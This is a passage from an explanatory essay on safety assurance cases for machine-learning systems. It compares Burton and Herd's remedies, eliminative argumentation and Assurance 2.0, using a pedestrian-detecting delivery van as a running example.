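Burton and Herd suggest requiring the system to detect all obstacles, human or not. This would cover the crouching child, but it would not protect people about to enter the lane. Suppose a child stands at the kerb and steps out when the van is 8 metres away. At 10 metres per second, the van travels 5 metres before full braking begins and hits the child at 8 metres per second. A driver who had recognised a child might have slowed to 5 metres per second beforehand and stopped in less than 5 metres. If the van treated every object at the kerb with the same caution, it would also slow to that speed for every post box.

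Burton and Herd also suggest stricter assumptions about the environment. For example, engineers could restrict the van to a fenced depot where everyone wears a reflective vest. They would then need to know how often somebody gets in without a vest. Staff at the gate can count this, so a problem on level 4 becomes one that engineers can address with statistics. The van would be much less useful, however. Burton and Herd warn that the achievable confidence depends on the actual complexity of the environment, not the complexity that engineers assume. Assuming that everyone wears a vest provides no protection if children can climb through the fence.

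The third remedy is continuous assurance, which means revising the argument as evidence arrives. Before release, engineers repeatedly collect data, train and test the network, analyse its failures, and add requirements where the analysis shows a need. After release, they may be able to relax the restrictions if observations support their assumptions, but only after repeating the assurance process. If observations contradict the assumptions, they may have to restrict the system or withdraw it until they have a new argument.

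Evidence collected after a system is released cannot justify the decision to release it. Continuous assurance therefore needs initial restrictions tight enough for the argument to succeed without that evidence. The later decision to relax those restrictions can also be wrong. Waymo put its taxis back on freeways in June 2026 after a software update, and in November three of them entered a closed construction zone.

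Burton and Herd also require an argument that an update improving one property does not unacceptably degrade another. For Waymo's August 2025 release, a check of only the new predictions' quality could have missed their effect on taxis waiting for school buses.

Burton and Herd think a convincing argument may be possible when the environment and task are uncertain but engineers understand the system well, or when the task is well defined but the network is opaque, as with the ACAS Xu networks. When the environment, the task and the system are all highly uncertain, they consider a convincing argument inconceivable with the methods available in 2023. A deep network that recognises pedestrians on open roads seems to belong in this last group unless its developers restrict where it operates.

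Burton and Herd report that ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which was still in development when they wrote, is based on ISO 21448 and its distinction between specification and performance insufficiencies. This common vocabulary does not settle how much evidence is enough, and they found no industry consensus at the time on which methods suffice to evaluate an ML function in a safety-critical setting.

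### Starting from reasons for doubt

Burton and Herd start with the claims that engineers want to establish and then look for weaknesses, whereas *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) starts with the weaknesses. In this approach, now known as eliminative argumentation, confidence in a claim grows only as engineers eliminate defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the claim. There are three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason why the conclusion may not follow even if the evidence is sound.

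Goodenough and colleagues work through the claim that the designers of a medical device have dealt with entry errors caused by its keypad. Three things could rebut it: users may press two keys at once, users may misread the markings, or one press may register twice. Dealing with all three would still not establish the claim, because the argument also depends on the rule that if the designers have dealt with all the identified errors, they have dealt with all such errors. Engineers often leave this rule unstated. Goodenough and colleagues write it down and attach an undercutting defeater, that the designers may not have identified every relevant design error.

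Someone who doubts the van's requirements can proceed in the same way. The claim is that the requirements cover everyone the van may meet in its lane, and the evidence is a survey of the route:

| Type of defeater | Doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A child may crouch in the lane | Add a requirement for children in any posture |
| Undermining | The survey took place in the school holidays | Repeat it in term time |
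| Undercutting | The van may meet someone unlike anybody in the survey | None yet |

Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as how many of the identified doubts have been eliminated. The van's engineers have eliminated two out of three, written 2|3. The 2|3 is neither a fraction nor the probability that the claim is true. Its main use is to draw attention to the remaining doubt.

This count can mislead when it is read as a score. With the same requirements, the engineers would have reached 2|2, which the method defines as total confidence, if they had never thought of the undercutting defeater. They could also have reported 14|15 by adding twelve trivial doubts and dismissing them all. Goodenough and colleagues consider the second number less interesting than the doubts still open. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that the method doesn't define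 how much confidence should rise when engineers resolve a doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that superficial arguments and "confidence-inflating" defeaters often undermine the evaluation of assurance cases.

### A doubt that blocks the whole case

Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, combines a positive argument with a search for defeaters. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), calls for reasoning that is deductive wherever possible, so that a claim must be true if everything supporting it is true. Each step has the form

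side claim ∧ subclaims ⇒ parent claim

where ∧ means "and". When engineers divide a claim into cases, the side claim is that they have included every case. They therefore have to state the claim of completeness explicitly and support it.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, illustrate this with a newly installed electric light. The argument that the light is OK covers the bulb, the switch and the wiring, with a side claim that nothing else matters. Someone objects that all three may work now but fail soon. Investigating this doubt shows that "OK" should also have meant that the light would keep working for some time. The doubt exposed a specification insufficiency, because the original claim was too vague, though the example was designed to illustrate the method.

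Suppose the van's engineers have divided the people in its lane into standing adults, wheelchair users and cyclists, and a reviewer raises the doubt that the list overlooks someone. Even before anyone investigates the doubt, the side claim becomes "unsupported", and so does every claim above it, up to the claim that the van is acceptably safe. In eliminative argumentation, the same doubt would keep the score below full confidence, and in Assurance 2.0 it would prevent the engineers from completing the case.

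Developers who doubt that their list is complete can refute the doubt, confirm it and change the requirements, or accept it as a residual risk. If they discover that the list omits crouching children, they confirm the doubt and add a requirement for this fourth group. The same doubt then applies to the new list. They can hardly refute it on an open road, so they must either restrict where the van drives or accept the risk that the list still omits someone.

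In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) sort residual doubts into three grades by likelihood and consequences. A significant doubt exceeds the threshold for concern alone, so engineers must eliminate or mitigate it. A minor doubt is below the threshold, but many minor doubts together may exceed it. Negligible doubts stay below it even in large numbers. A doubt about an unknown kind of pedestrian is hard to grade because nobody knows how often the van will meet one or whether the detector will miss it. Bloomfield and Rushby rely on experts' best efforts for such judgements.

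They derive a limit on the probability that a claim C is false. C can be false only if the argument has a gap, some of its evidence is wrong, or one of its reasoning steps does not apply. Adding the probabilities gives

P(C is false) ≤ P(gaps) + P(faulty evidence) + P(faulty reasoning)

If the van's engineers estimate the probabilities of the three residual doubts at 2%, 1% and 1%, the probability that the claim is false is at most 4%. This limit holds only if there are no other residual doubts, a condition that Bloomfield and Rushby state explicitly. If the engineers have overlooked a possible missing requirement, or gap, whose probability is 10%, the limit rises to 14%.

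Assurance 2.0 also offers a way to judge evidence that no requirement is missing. Engineers compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose reviewers find no missing requirement. If the requirements are complete, that result is certain. If one is missing and reviewers overlook such omissions 80% of the time, the result has a probability of 0.8. The ratio is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, so the review is weak evidence of completeness. If reviewers overlooked such omissions only 5% of the time, the ratio would be 20. An engineer who had considered completeness as likely as not would then raise its probability to 95%, compared with 56% after the weaker review.

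Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers writing an assurance case for an existing system may be unable to find reasons why an ML component has the properties they claim for it. Their alternative is an architecture that requires little or no trust in the component. For the van, that might mean using a laser scanner and a simple program to brake for anything solid in its path.

### The list of doubts may be incomplete

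Both methods face a regress. Let d₁ to dₙ be the listed reasons why a system might be unsafe. An eliminative argument has two premises:

unsafe ⇒ d₁ or d₂ or … or dₙ

none of d₁ to dₙ is true

An eliminative argument lists the reasons a system might be unsafe, rules out each one, and concludes that the system is not unsafe. The argument is sound only if the list contains every reason. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, describes an eliminative argument as one that identifies all sources of doubt. To show that they had identified them all, engineers would have to list the reasons their list might be incomplete, and the new list could be incomplete too.

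Goodenough and colleagues accept that people could raise doubts forever. They reply that this is true of every safety case, and that eliminative argumentation only makes it visible. In practice, engineers stop when they consider no further doubt credible, and they mark that point with a symbol that *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists as an "argument terminator".

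Bloomfield and Rushby have a similar stopping rule, which they call indefeasibility. Engineers may stop when they are confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that nobody can know that all hazards have been identified. An argument based on a list of hazards therefore shows that engineers know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe, not that it is safe in all circumstances.

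These replies are convincing as a defence of the practice, since a list of doubts, like a list of hazards, can be useful without being complete. They are less convincing as a basis for confidence, because the engineers who might overlook a doubt also decide which doubts are credible. Some Cruise staff called the scenario in their company's crash an "insane hypothetical", and they might have dismissed it if a reviewer had raised it beforehand. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording the reasons for dismissing a doubt, the underlying assumptions and the possible impact, so that others can audit the decision. Bloomfield and colleagues let engineers keep refuted doubts in the finished case as commentary, but report disagreement about whether evaluators should see them.

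The regress also matters less for omissions that people in the company have the knowledge to spot. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow the term "unknown knowns" from the philosopher Slavoj Žižek for assumptions that people make without being aware of them. Uber's omission was similar, because the company prepared its operators for jaywalkers but not its software. A search for doubts that included the people who trained the operators would have had a good chance of exposing this. A search inside a company can't be expected to reveal a hazard that nobody there knows about.

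For those hazards, the remaining option is to keep the safety case open to revision. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that traditional safety cases assume engineers have analysed all hazards, whereas developers of modern AI systems discover some capabilities and failures only after training. They therefore want developers to update the case continually with results from tests and operation. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the most capable AI models. The top safety claim remains unsupported until developers have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. If they conclude that the argument fails for a system already in use, they may have to take the system offline.

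### Measuring whether the doubts find real omissions

The regress leaves open the practical question of whether searching for doubts helps engineers find missing requirements they would otherwise overlook. Bloomfield and colleagues cite reports that eliminative argumentation has worked on real systems, including the one that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage. These reports are evidence that engineers can use the method on a large system, but judging how well it finds omissions would also require knowing how many it missed. *Defeater Cards* proposes a way to document doubts but does not test whether those doubts expose real gaps.

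Companies could collect the missing evidence by recording each doubt with its date and comparing the record with later events on the road. Before Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, somebody might have written that another rule could override the duty to wait for a school bus. If that doubt had been dismissed, the December recall would show that the search had found the problem but that the doubt had been wrongly rejected. A recall with no matching doubt would count as a miss for the search.

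Counting only problems found on the road would make the search look worse than it is, because many of the omissions it finds are fixed before release. Suppose a search finds 15 real omissions before release and five more are discovered on the road. The search missed at least a quarter of all the omissions, since others may still be undiscovered. If it missed omissions at the same rate in the next system, it would be at most four times as likely to find nothing when the requirements were complete as when one was missing.
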